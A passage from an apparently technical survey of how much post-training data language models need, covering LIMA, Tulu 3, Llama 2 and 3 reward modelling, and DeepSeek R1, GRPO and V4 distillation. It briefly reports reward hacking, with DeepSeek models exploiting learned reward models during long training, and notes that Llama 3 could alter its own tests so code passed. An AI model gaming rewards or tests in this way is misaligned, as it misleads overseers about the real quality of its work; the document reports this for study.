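| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 (easier competition) | 53.0% | 86.8% | 93.5% |
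| MATH500 | 70.8% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 24.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| LiveCodeBench 2023–24 (programming) | 36.2% | 43.7% | 64.5% |

Most of the improvement in mathematics and science came from the first 100,000 examples, after which the MATH500 score barely changed. The other 1.1 million examples still added 12 to 15 points on the AIME exams and 21 on programming. A developer who looked only at MATH500 would have missed these gains. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests specialist knowledge across many disciplines, no amount of data helped, and the full set lowered the student's score slightly, from 12.7% to 10.2%. This result fits the origin claim, at least for knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain.

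Guha and colleagues also trained the student on the small LIMO and s1 datasets, using R1's solutions for s1, but it performed better when trained on their own data. Their results come close to a direct test of the quantity claim. All the mathematics questions came from one source, and performance in mathematics kept rising well past 31,600 examples. The researchers also tripled the number of mathematics questions they filtered to reach the final size, which should have kept the selection from becoming much looser. Supporters of the claim can reply that 16 different solutions to a problem are a kind of diversity. If so, a developer can add diversity by running the teacher again, and the claim gives little reason to stop at a thousand examples.

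The best public evidence on general assistants, which need many skills at once, comes from *Tulu 3*, the Allen Institute for AI's post-training recipe for Llama 3.1. The researchers trained the model on samples of different sizes from their SFT mixture, keeping the proportions of its parts the same. The full mixture gave the highest average score. Mathematics scores rose a great deal as the data increased, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell. The researchers had not found a plateau, but they stopped at the full mixture because they had set aside their remaining prompts for preference training. In an earlier test, making more than two passes through a fixed data set brought no further benefit, so repeating old examples was no substitute for adding new ones.

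They also removed one part of the mixture at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's training. Removing the mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score from 76.2% to 64.1% but hardly changed the programming and general knowledge scores. Removing the examples written for invented personas, many of which contain precise constraints, lowered the instruction-following score from 72.8% to 53.6%. Repeated runs with different random seeds changed this model's average by only about 0.3 points, so drops this large are not noise. Much of a large mixture's size therefore comes from adding separate data for each skill. This agrees with LIMA's dialogue results, where adding 30 examples of the missing kind helped more than the first thousand examples had.

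Pretraining still made a bigger difference than any of these changes. After training on the same SFT mixture, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4%. Removing all the mathematics examples from Llama's training lowered its score by only 8 points. The origin claim predicts this pattern, which is also compatible with a steady return on more data.

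The Tulu researchers tested the effect of adding new prompts to preference data separately from the effect of adding new pairs. DPO worked better as they added preference pairs with new prompts. When they instead kept the same 64,000 prompts and formed more pairs from the existing responses, 383,000 pairs did no better on average than 64,000, and a few scores fell. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest support for the quantity claim. It also gives developers a reason to keep collecting prompts. Meta had already seen its Llama 2 reward models improve as it collected more comparisons.

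### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the dose of reinforcement learning in GPU-hours, each of which is one processor running for an hour. In a project based at Meta they used more than 400,000. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tracked its pass rate on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

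R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of compute C. A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. The other two parameters describe efficiency. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs. In the longest run, B was about 1.7. With that value, a model has made 76% of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 97% at eight times.

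Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, which gave an estimated ceiling of 64.5% for the pass rate. They then trained for another 50,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate leveled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same early data put the ceiling at 100%. Extrapolating any curve of the kind that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted is therefore risky.

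Several design choices seemed to raise the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Two newer loss functions, larger batches and room for longer responses also raised it substantially. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices mainly affected efficiency. For example, training reached nearly the same ceiling sooner when the processors that generate attempts no longer had to wait for those that update the model.

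The division is less clear than it looks. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals reduced only efficiency and left the ceiling unchanged within an error margin of two points. Going back to the older loss function, for instance, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. A ceiling in one of these experiments can therefore come from a flaw in the training method that another setting would fix. A plateau in SFT could have the same cause.

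None of these runs tested whether more distinct problems would help. One pass through the data took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours went through the same problems about ten times. Repetition helped here, unlike in the Tulu researchers' SFT, probably because the model produces new attempts on each pass. These results don't contradict the quantity claim, which concerns demonstrations, but they show that a developer with a fixed set of prompts can still have reason to do a very long run. They don't give much support to small demonstration sets either, because Khatri and colleagues had already put the model through what they call small-scale SFT, which covered about 32 billion tokens in four passes, before reinforcement learning began.

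Work from 2026 supports the general picture but not a single curve that fits every case. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical reasons why both a saturating curve and a straight line, on which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, should fit over a limited range. How well either predicted later training depended on the mix of training data and the subject of the test. In the same paper, reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems improved mathematics in both a Qwen and a Gemma model, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other worse. SFT on 40,000 mathematics demonstrations lowered the Gemma model's scores on all the tasks outside mathematics. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found predictable improvement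 in two video games but argues against expecting such laws in every environment.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Doing this with large language models would be too expensive, so they pretrained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. Post-training data therefore seem to help a model more when it has had more pretraining. Shen and colleagues note that most of their runs were too short to show whether improvement would level off, because a saturating curve looks like a straight line until it begins to flatten.

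Their chess models' chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt kept going up, but in the same run, the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts stayed almost flat.

### Why LIMA's grades leveled off

Most of the difference between LIMA's plateau and the rising curves is probably due to what each study measured. LIMA used grades from ChatGPT that depended mostly on presentation, and Zhou and colleagues began their comparison at 2,000 examples. Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors had already leveled off at 100 examples, so ChatGPT's grades probably had little room to rise beyond 2,000.

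Raghavendra and colleagues also showed that such a judge's preferences can differ sharply from accuracy. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version 46.5%. But GPT-4o, comparing their responses using the LIMA paper's instructions, preferred the LIMA version's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K version's in 0.24%. This is an extreme case, because GSM8K solutions are terse and have an odd layout, and on two-fact questions the judge did favor the more accurate model. Still, a judge that can so strongly prefer the less accurate model could easily miss a gradual gain in accuracy.

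The match between training and test data also matters. LIMA's test prompts covered many kinds of requests, and another thousand Stack Exchange answers would have had little relevance to most of them. In the benchmark studies, nearly every new example gave the model practice in the skill being tested. On the same benchmark, doubling the data from 1,000 examples raised the score more than twice as much with Conifer's constrained prompts as with Dolly's ordinary ones. Dolly is more like LIMA's data than Conifer is, and its score rose slowly, by about six points between 1,000 and 15,000 examples. An improvement that small might not show up in helpfulness ratings on a six-level scale.

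Model size is a weaker explanation. Zhou and colleagues ran their comparison on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the Llama 2 model of the same size still improved at mathematics, from a fitted 15% at 1,000 examples to 21% at 7,500. Stronger models did gain more from extra data. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples added about 2 points to that Llama 2 model's score, 4.5 to Llama 3 8B's and 5.5 to Llama 3 70B's. If that pattern holds, the case for collecting more task-specific data became stronger as base models improved.

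## What Meta reported for Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta, where most of the work on LIMA took place, published unusually full accounts of how it post-trained its next two families of models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers a family that goes up to 405 billion. Both recipes predate today's reasoning models and are out of date, but they show that Meta largely agreed with LIMA about demonstrations and then collected far more data of other kinds.

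### Llama 2's demonstrations

Meta began Llama 2's SFT with public instruction-tuning data. Touvron and colleagues found that many third-party datasets lacked the diversity and quality needed for dialogue, so they set aside millions of those examples and paid vendors to produce new ones. Annotators wrote both the prompts and the responses, and one prompt asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table. The researchers report that results "notably improved" with the new data and call the finding "similar in spirit" to LIMA's, but they don't give scores for the model before and after the change.

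Meta concluded that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough for Llama 2 and stopped at 27,540. It endorsed the principle that a limited, clean set can be enough, but it used 27 times as many demonstrations as LIMA and about twice as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Meta didn't report how a model trained on only the first thousand would have performed.

Meta's researchers compared 180 human-written responses with responses from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good. They then moved annotators from writing responses to comparing them, partly because they considered this a better use of people's time. They also found that models trained on data from different vendors differed markedly in quality.

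For some narrow skills, a small set of examples seemed to be enough. To give the model a sense of time, the researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations tied to particular dates, such as a question about how long ago Barack Obama became president. In dozens of manual tests, the model consistently organized its knowledge by date. The researchers suggest that it had learned more about time in pretraining than people had assumed. LIMA's result with 30 added dialogues is similar, and the evidence in both cases is informal.

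### Fourteen batches of comparisons

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two different versions of the model, and rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Some annotators judged helpfulness, while others judged safety and wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. The researchers excluded cases in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

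Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. More than half of the comparisons came in the last four batches. The conversations also became longer, with the average example growing from 547 tokens to 1,008.

Touvron and colleagues give a larger total of 2,919,326 comparisons, which includes seven public datasets. Over a million of the public comparisons came from Stack Exchange, LIMA's largest source. Meta used the public data to train its first reward models while it waited for its own, and kept using some of it because it did no visible harm. The larger total is a count of the comparisons available, and neither of the final reward models was trained on all of them.

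Meta needed new batches of comparisons partly because the chat model kept changing. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, and each new version of the chat model wrote somewhat different responses, so the researchers collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions before each round of tuning. Some of the 1.4 million comparisons replaced outdated data, so Meta would have needed fewer to judge a model that stayed the same.

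### Training the reward models

Meta used the InstructGPT ranking loss with one addition:

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )

As before, r is the score, y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ is the rejected one. The new term m is a margin that depends on the annotator's rating. In the larger of the two versions Meta tested, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. If the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3. With that margin, the gap has to grow to four points for the loss to fall to 0.31. The margin pushes the model to separate the scores of clearly different responses more widely.

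The margin made little difference to accuracy. The larger margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs rated "significantly better", and from 62.5% to 62.9% across all pairs. The margin also pushed scores toward the extremes, which can cause trouble later because reinforcement learning is sensitive to how scores are distributed.

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is safe but unhelpful, so Touvron and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each. They started both from a version of the chat model and trained them for one pass through the data, because longer training could cause overfitting. On Meta's helpfulness test, where guessing would score 50%, the helpfulness model matched annotators' choices 63.2% of the time, the safety model 56.2% and GPT-4 58.6%.

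These figures are low mainly because many pairs were close. The helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of the pairs with the strongest preference but only 54.7% of the near-ties. Near-ties became much more common as the chat model improved, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. A comparison in the last batch therefore probably improved the reward model less than one in an early batch.

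Even so, reward model accuracy had not leveled off. The researchers trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of the weekly data, and accuracy generally rose with both the amount of data and model size. They took this as a sign that more annotation would bring further improvement.

The curve is weaker evidence against the quantity claim than it may seem, because later batches contained harder prompts, longer conversations and responses from better models. The researchers set aside 1,000 test examples from each batch. If they measured the curve on all these examples together, a reward model trained only on early batches had to score kinds of responses it had never seen. Later batches might then have helped because they resembled the newer test examples, whatever the amount of data. The distinction matters less to a developer, who has to buy the next batch either way. Touvron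 and colleagues also assume that a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model, other things being equal, but they don't plot the chat model's quality against the number of comparisons.

A year later, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA built the preference dataset in *HelpSteer2* from only 10,681 pairs of responses. At least three people rated each response, and the researchers and their vendor discarded about half of the ratings. A 340-billion-parameter reward model trained on this set scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and led the test's main ranking in June 2024.

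Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B on different datasets. It scored 88.8% with their data and 73.9% with a much larger public set from Anthropic. As with LIMA and Alpaca, a small, carefully made dataset beat a larger, older one. But RewardBench pairs have a known better answer, while Meta needed a reward model that stayed accurate as its chat model improved. Given NVIDIA's result, Meta could probably have trained a respectable reward model on far fewer comparisons, but ten thousand might not have been enough for five rounds of training.

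### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF, called V1 to V5. The first four used only rejection sampling. For each prompt, the researchers had the current 70-billion-parameter model write several responses, kept the one with the highest reward score, and trained the model on it as a new demonstration. Meta also trained the smaller chat models on these responses, a form of distillation.

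Up to V3, the researchers drew responses only from the previous version. This made the model better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions largely fixed the problem. A developer that continues training on new data may therefore have to include some of the old data to preserve existing skills.

After V4, Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on top of rejection sampling. For a prompt p and a response g, the model was trained to maximize

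R(g | p) = R̃(g | p) − β · D_KL( π(g | p) ‖ π₀(g | p) )

R̃ is a rescaled reward score. It came from the safety model if the researchers had marked the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. The second term penalizes drift from the original model, as in InstructGPT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the probabilities of the current model π have moved from those of the original model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The penalty also made training more stable.

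PPO training ran for 200 to 400 steps with a batch of 512 per step, which implies roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses. Each step took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its PPO training took between 18 and 37 hours.

Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the final version won more than 60% of the time. Human raters found the two much closer. On about 4,000 prompts, none of which involved coding or reasoning, Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. Later versions used more comparison data, but they also had more rounds of training, and the last added PPO, so these results can't show how much the extra data contributed.

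### Demonstrations against comparisons

Meta bought about 51 comparisons for every demonstration (1,418,091 divided by 27,540). The difference in text is also very large.

| | Items | Average tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA demonstrations | 1,000 | 750 | 750,000 |
| Llama 2 demonstrations | 27,540 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama 2 comparisons, one response counted | 1,418,091 | 798.5 | 1.13 billion |

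On this count, the comparisons contained about 1,500 times as much text as LIMA's training set. Counting the second response in each comparison would bring the total to nearly 1.5 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues don't report the length of their demonstrations, but they fine-tuned on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Even if each of the 27,540 demonstrations had filled a sequence, they would have contained only a tenth as much text as the comparisons.

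The token count overstates what the annotators supplied, however, because models wrote the responses and annotators chose between two at a time. Each choice carries at most one bit, so all 1.4 million would fit in a file of less than 180 kilobytes. The ratings raise the limit to three bits per comparison. Annotators also wrote a prompt for each comparison, averaging 31 tokens, or about 45 million tokens in total. Collecting comparisons therefore also gave Meta a very large and varied set of prompts.

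The ratio of 51 to 1 also leaves out demonstrations that models wrote. Meta stopped paying people to write demonstrations after collecting 27,540, but it kept training on new ones from every round of rejection sampling, so the chat model probably learned to imitate many more responses than that.

Meta didn't publish what the comparisons cost. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post written as the models came out, estimates the cost from typical vendor rates but gives inconsistent figures: about $25 million in its summary and a corrected figure of more than $8 million further down. That would be between $6 and $18 per comparison. The post also notes that Meta released neither the comparisons nor the reward models, so outside researchers couldn't repeat the accuracy experiment.

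### Six rounds for Llama 3

Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as it used for Llama 2. It also did more post-training, even though a better base model might be expected to need less. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training, each with new comparisons and new SFT data.

In each round, annotators compared responses from several of the latest models and sometimes edited the better one. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It then sampled typically 10 to 30 responses to each of the annotators' prompts and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Meta fine-tuned on these responses together with other data, most of it synthetic, and finished the round with DPO on the most recent comparisons. It also tried PPO, but DPO took less compute and performed better, especially at following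 instructions.

Two of the changes suggest that some of Llama 2's comparison data had been of little use. Meta dropped the margin from the ranking loss because the margin helped less as the data grew. It also discarded comparisons rated below "better", so it no longer trained on near-ties, which had become common in Llama 2's later batches.

The biggest change was in who wrote the demonstrations. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) says that synthetic data made up the "vast majority" of its SFT examples. People wrote only 2.4% of the SFT data for languages other than English. The rest came from other language datasets (44.2%), translated reasoning problems (34.6%) and rejection sampling (18.8%).

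For programming alone, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples. About a million came from a procedure that used the results of running code:

1. The researchers gave the model random code snippets and had it invent programming problems based on them.
2. The model wrote a solution, and software checked it for errors in syntax and style.
3. The model wrote tests for its solution, and the researchers ran them.
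4. When anything failed, the model received the error message and tried again.
5. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the training set.

About a fifth of the solutions failed the researchers' checks at first and passed after revision. Passing didn't prove that a solution was right, because the model could also change the tests to fit its code. The researchers produced a further 1.2 million examples by having the model explain or document existing code, then reconstruct the code from its own description. They kept the examples with the most faithful reconstructions. They also translated programs into less common languages, for example from Python into PHP.

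Meta ran the solutions to check them because an early attempt without that feedback had failed. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked solutions didn't help and could even make it worse. This supports the quantity claim, since more examples of the same quality didn't improve the model. The checks added information that wasn't in the model's own output, and with them Meta could use a million examples.

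Generating good examples also took a lot of training beforehand. To get better code data, Meta branched off a copy of the model during pretraining and trained it on another trillion tokens, mostly code, which is half as many tokens as Llama 2's entire pretraining. Meta then used the copy to help annotators and to produce responses for rejection sampling.

### How Meta filtered the data

Since models had written most of the training data, much of the remaining work was filtering. Meta used simple rules to deal with problems such as excessive emojis, exclamation points and apologies. To judge quality, it used a reward model and ratings from Llama 3, which often disagreed. An example counted as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or Llama 3 gave it the highest rating. Meta also estimated difficulty, for instance by counting the separate intentions in a prompt.

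To remove near-duplicates, the researchers grouped similar dialogues and ranked the dialogues in each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. They worked down each ranking and kept a dialogue only if it was different enough from those already kept. LIMA recommends much the same combination of quality and diversity, but here software made the selection from a far larger collection.

When Meta's researchers kept only code examples that a Llama model rated perfect for correctness and style, benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed many of the hardest prompts. Scores recovered after they revised the responses to some of those prompts until they passed the filter. Strict selection for quality can therefore reduce the difficulty and variety of the data, which a developer also needs.

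The best amount of data for one skill could still be small. Leaving long documents out of SFT seriously damaged the ability to handle them that the model had learned in pretraining. Meta found that making them about 0.1% of the SFT examples gave the best balance between long and short tasks. But those examples averaged 38,000 tokens, so they made up about 5% of the text.

Meta also largely accepted the claim that a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The researchers took passages from the pretraining data, generated questions about them and checked the model's answers. When the answers sounded informative but were consistently wrong, they generated a refusal as the training example. Meta still needed post-training data, because the researchers had to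 find out which facts the model could reliably recall.

### The totals Meta left out

The often-cited figure of 10 million annotated examples for Llama 3 comes from Meta's model card, a short technical description that accompanies a release. Meta says there that the fine-tuning data included public instruction datasets and "over 10M human-annotated examples". The figure doesn't appear in the announcement that Meta (2024) published with the first Llama 3 models in April 2024. In the card, Meta doesn't define an example or separate demonstrations from comparisons. Meta's researchers split conversations into one comparison example per turn, so if Meta counted the same way for the card, the 10 million could have come from far fewer conversations.

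Three months later, the card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* listed "over 25M synthetically generated examples" and no longer mentioned human-annotated ones. The two numbers cover different releases and kinds of data, so they don't show that the dataset grew two and a half times. The Llama 3 paper describes new human comparisons in every round, so people were still contributing data.

The paper breaks down the data by percentage but gives no totals.

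| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations written by people | 27,540 | Not published |
| All demonstrations, including models' | Not published | Not published |
| In-house comparisons | 1,418,091 | Not published |
| Average tokens per comparison, one response counted | 798.5 | 1,041.6 |
| Rounds after the first SFT model | 5 | 6 rounds, each including SFT |
| Responses sampled per prompt | Not published | Usually 10 to 30 |
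| Near-tied comparisons | Kept | Discarded |

Code made up 14.89% of the examples in Llama 3's general SFT mixture. If the mixture included all 2.7 million synthetic code examples, it would have had at least 18 million examples in total, which is consistent with the 25 million on the model card. But Meta repeated some sources and used only part of others, so the true number could be quite different.

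The length of training doesn't show how many examples Meta used either. Meta fine-tuned its largest models for 8,500 to 9,000 steps but didn't report the number of examples per step. At 512 examples per step, 9,000 steps would cover 4.6 million examples. Covering 25 million would take about 2,800 per step.

Wang and colleagues complained in mid-2024 that Meta had disclosed little more than the headline numbers for both families. The complaint was unfair about Llama 2, because its paper lists every batch of comparisons, though it doesn't separate helpfulness comparisons from safety ones. Meta's later paper on Llama 3 explains the methods in detail but doesn't give the number of comparisons, human-written demonstrations or examples removed by filtering. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out whether Meta still bought 51 comparisons for each demonstration, as it had for Llama 2, or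 how much of the data it generated was good enough to use.

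## Training reports for reasoning and agent models, 2025–2026

Meta used program tests to decide which synthetic examples to keep for Llama 3. In 2025 developers began using such checks as the reward in long reinforcement learning runs, and then turning the successful attempts into demonstrations for the next round of SFT. This let a model produce most of its own training data, as long as someone supplied problems and a way to check the answers.

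R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is the best-documented early case. Its solutions went into LIMO, OpenThoughts and the later version of s1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both R1, the finished product, and R1-Zero, an experiment that used no demonstrations.

### R1-Zero: no demonstrations

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and skipped SFT. The researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because people tend to leave out the steps where they check and correct themselves. They gave the model only a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer, each in its own tags.

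The reward gave equal weight to correctness, meaning a correct answer or a program that passed its tests, and to following the format. The researchers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that the model being trained learns to exploit such models during long training.

At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. The number of distinct questions is less clear. The paper's data table lists about 80,000 reasoning problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. But the researchers also say that training covered the data 1.6 times, which would imply about 208,000 questions, so the table may not describe this run exactly.

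R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts. Its responses also grew much longer, and it checked its work and changed its approach more often. This suggests that a strong base model can become good at competition mathematics without even a thousand demonstrations.

V3-Base had probably seen similar material before, though. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add synthetic data to pretraining, but found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The pretraining data also included a lot of mathematics and code. The researchers think this exposure let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Their view is close to the origin claim, but it doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning did more than select.

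### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which several later developers adopted. PPO, the algorithm Meta used for Llama 2, needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward from a partly written response. Such predictions are difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO instead compares each response with the others in its group:

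Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of responses to a prompt, rᵢ is the reward of response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training makes the response more or less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a problem and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The Olmo 3 version described earlier subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

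| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each correct solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model. As in the Olmo 3 version, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so many developers drop that problem from the training step.

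The full objective also limits how much the model can change. It stops rewarding increases in a good response's probability beyond a set multiple of its original value. DeepSeek set that multiple at 11 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, a very loose limit. As in InstructGPT and Llama 2, the objective penalizes drift from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The model could therefore move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

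### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English with Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

1. **A small starting set.** The researchers gathered thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then imitated these examples to rewrite the rest, and people checked the results.
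2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This used much the same method as R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the reasoning readable.
3. **A second SFT stage.** The researchers sampled many solutions from the model and kept only correct ones, which gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, partly from the data for an earlier DeepSeek model.
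4. **Final reinforcement learning.** This stage lasted 1,700 steps and mixed problems that a program could check with general requests scored by reward models.

| | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the starting set | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
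| After the second SFT stage | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

As the first two rows show, a starting set of a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score to 59.0%, achieving about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero had made with millions of attempts. But the examples came from R1-Zero, so DeepSeek had to complete R1-Zero's long training run first. In LIMO and s1, too, a small set passed on an ability that had been expensive to produce. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the set's limited size, though it didn't report results for a larger set.

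R1's second SFT stage used 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, roughly 5,700 times as much text as LIMA used. Mathematics and programming account for three-quarters of the examples and an even larger share of the tokens. R1 finished only two points above R1-Zero on AIME. It did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). R1 improved on R1-Zero mainly in usability. The scores don't show how much of that improvement required 800,000 examples, because each stage also changed the training method.

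The last stage improved general helpfulness the most, raising the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points. DeepSeek trained this stage's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons. To get them, it had its V3 model judge each pair of responses four times and discarded pairs that were nearly tied. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit them. So developers can't extend every kind of reinforcement learning indefinitely by generating more attempts, and the quality of the reward may set the limit.

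DeepSeek concluded that the key to reasoning is "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" rather than large-scale human annotation. It also acknowledged that R1 had received little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the work took so long, and that R1 was not much better at such work than its predecessor.

### Environments and specialists in DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4

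To train agents, developers need environments as well as problems. An environment is a workspace where the model can act, such as a copy of a code repository or a simulated customer database, plus a way to score the outcome. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported more than 1,800 synthetic environments and about 85,000 prompts for agent tasks. Only about 4,400 of those prompts came from the synthetic environments. Most of the others were search questions or programming tasks that used real tools.

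*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, programming, agent work and following instructions. It trained each specialist with SFT on data from its domain and then with GRPO. DeepSeek had trained V3.2 in a similar way but ended with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it replaced that last stage with on-policy distillation, in which more than ten specialists served as teachers for a single student model.

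The student writes its own response instead of imitating a teacher's, and the training compares the student's probabilities for each next token with those of the teachers. The quantity to minimize is

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist. A simpler version looks only at the token the student actually chose. If the student gave it a probability of 0.3 and the teacher 0.6, the training signal is log(0.6 / 0.3), or +0.69. If the teacher gave it only 0.1, the signal is −1.10. DeepSeek found that this shortcut made training unstable, so it compared probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

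The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives a single score to the whole response. The student can learn more from each prompt this way, if a good teacher exists. The method also fixes a weakness of training on ordinary demonstrations, where the student learns how to continue from a teacher's opening steps but not from its own mistakes.

For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model with the model being trained, which judges answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this needs only a "minimal set" of human annotations, but it doesn't give the number of annotations, demonstrations, prompts or environments. Much less is public about V4's data than about R1's. The only figure that suggests the scale is the capacity of the infrastructure, where a single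 cluster can run hundreds of thousands of isolated workspaces at once.

### Three other recipes from 2026

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* covers the company's first in-house reasoning model, which has about a trillion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. All three projects used SFT and reinforcement learning, but in different orders and with very different amounts of borrowed data.

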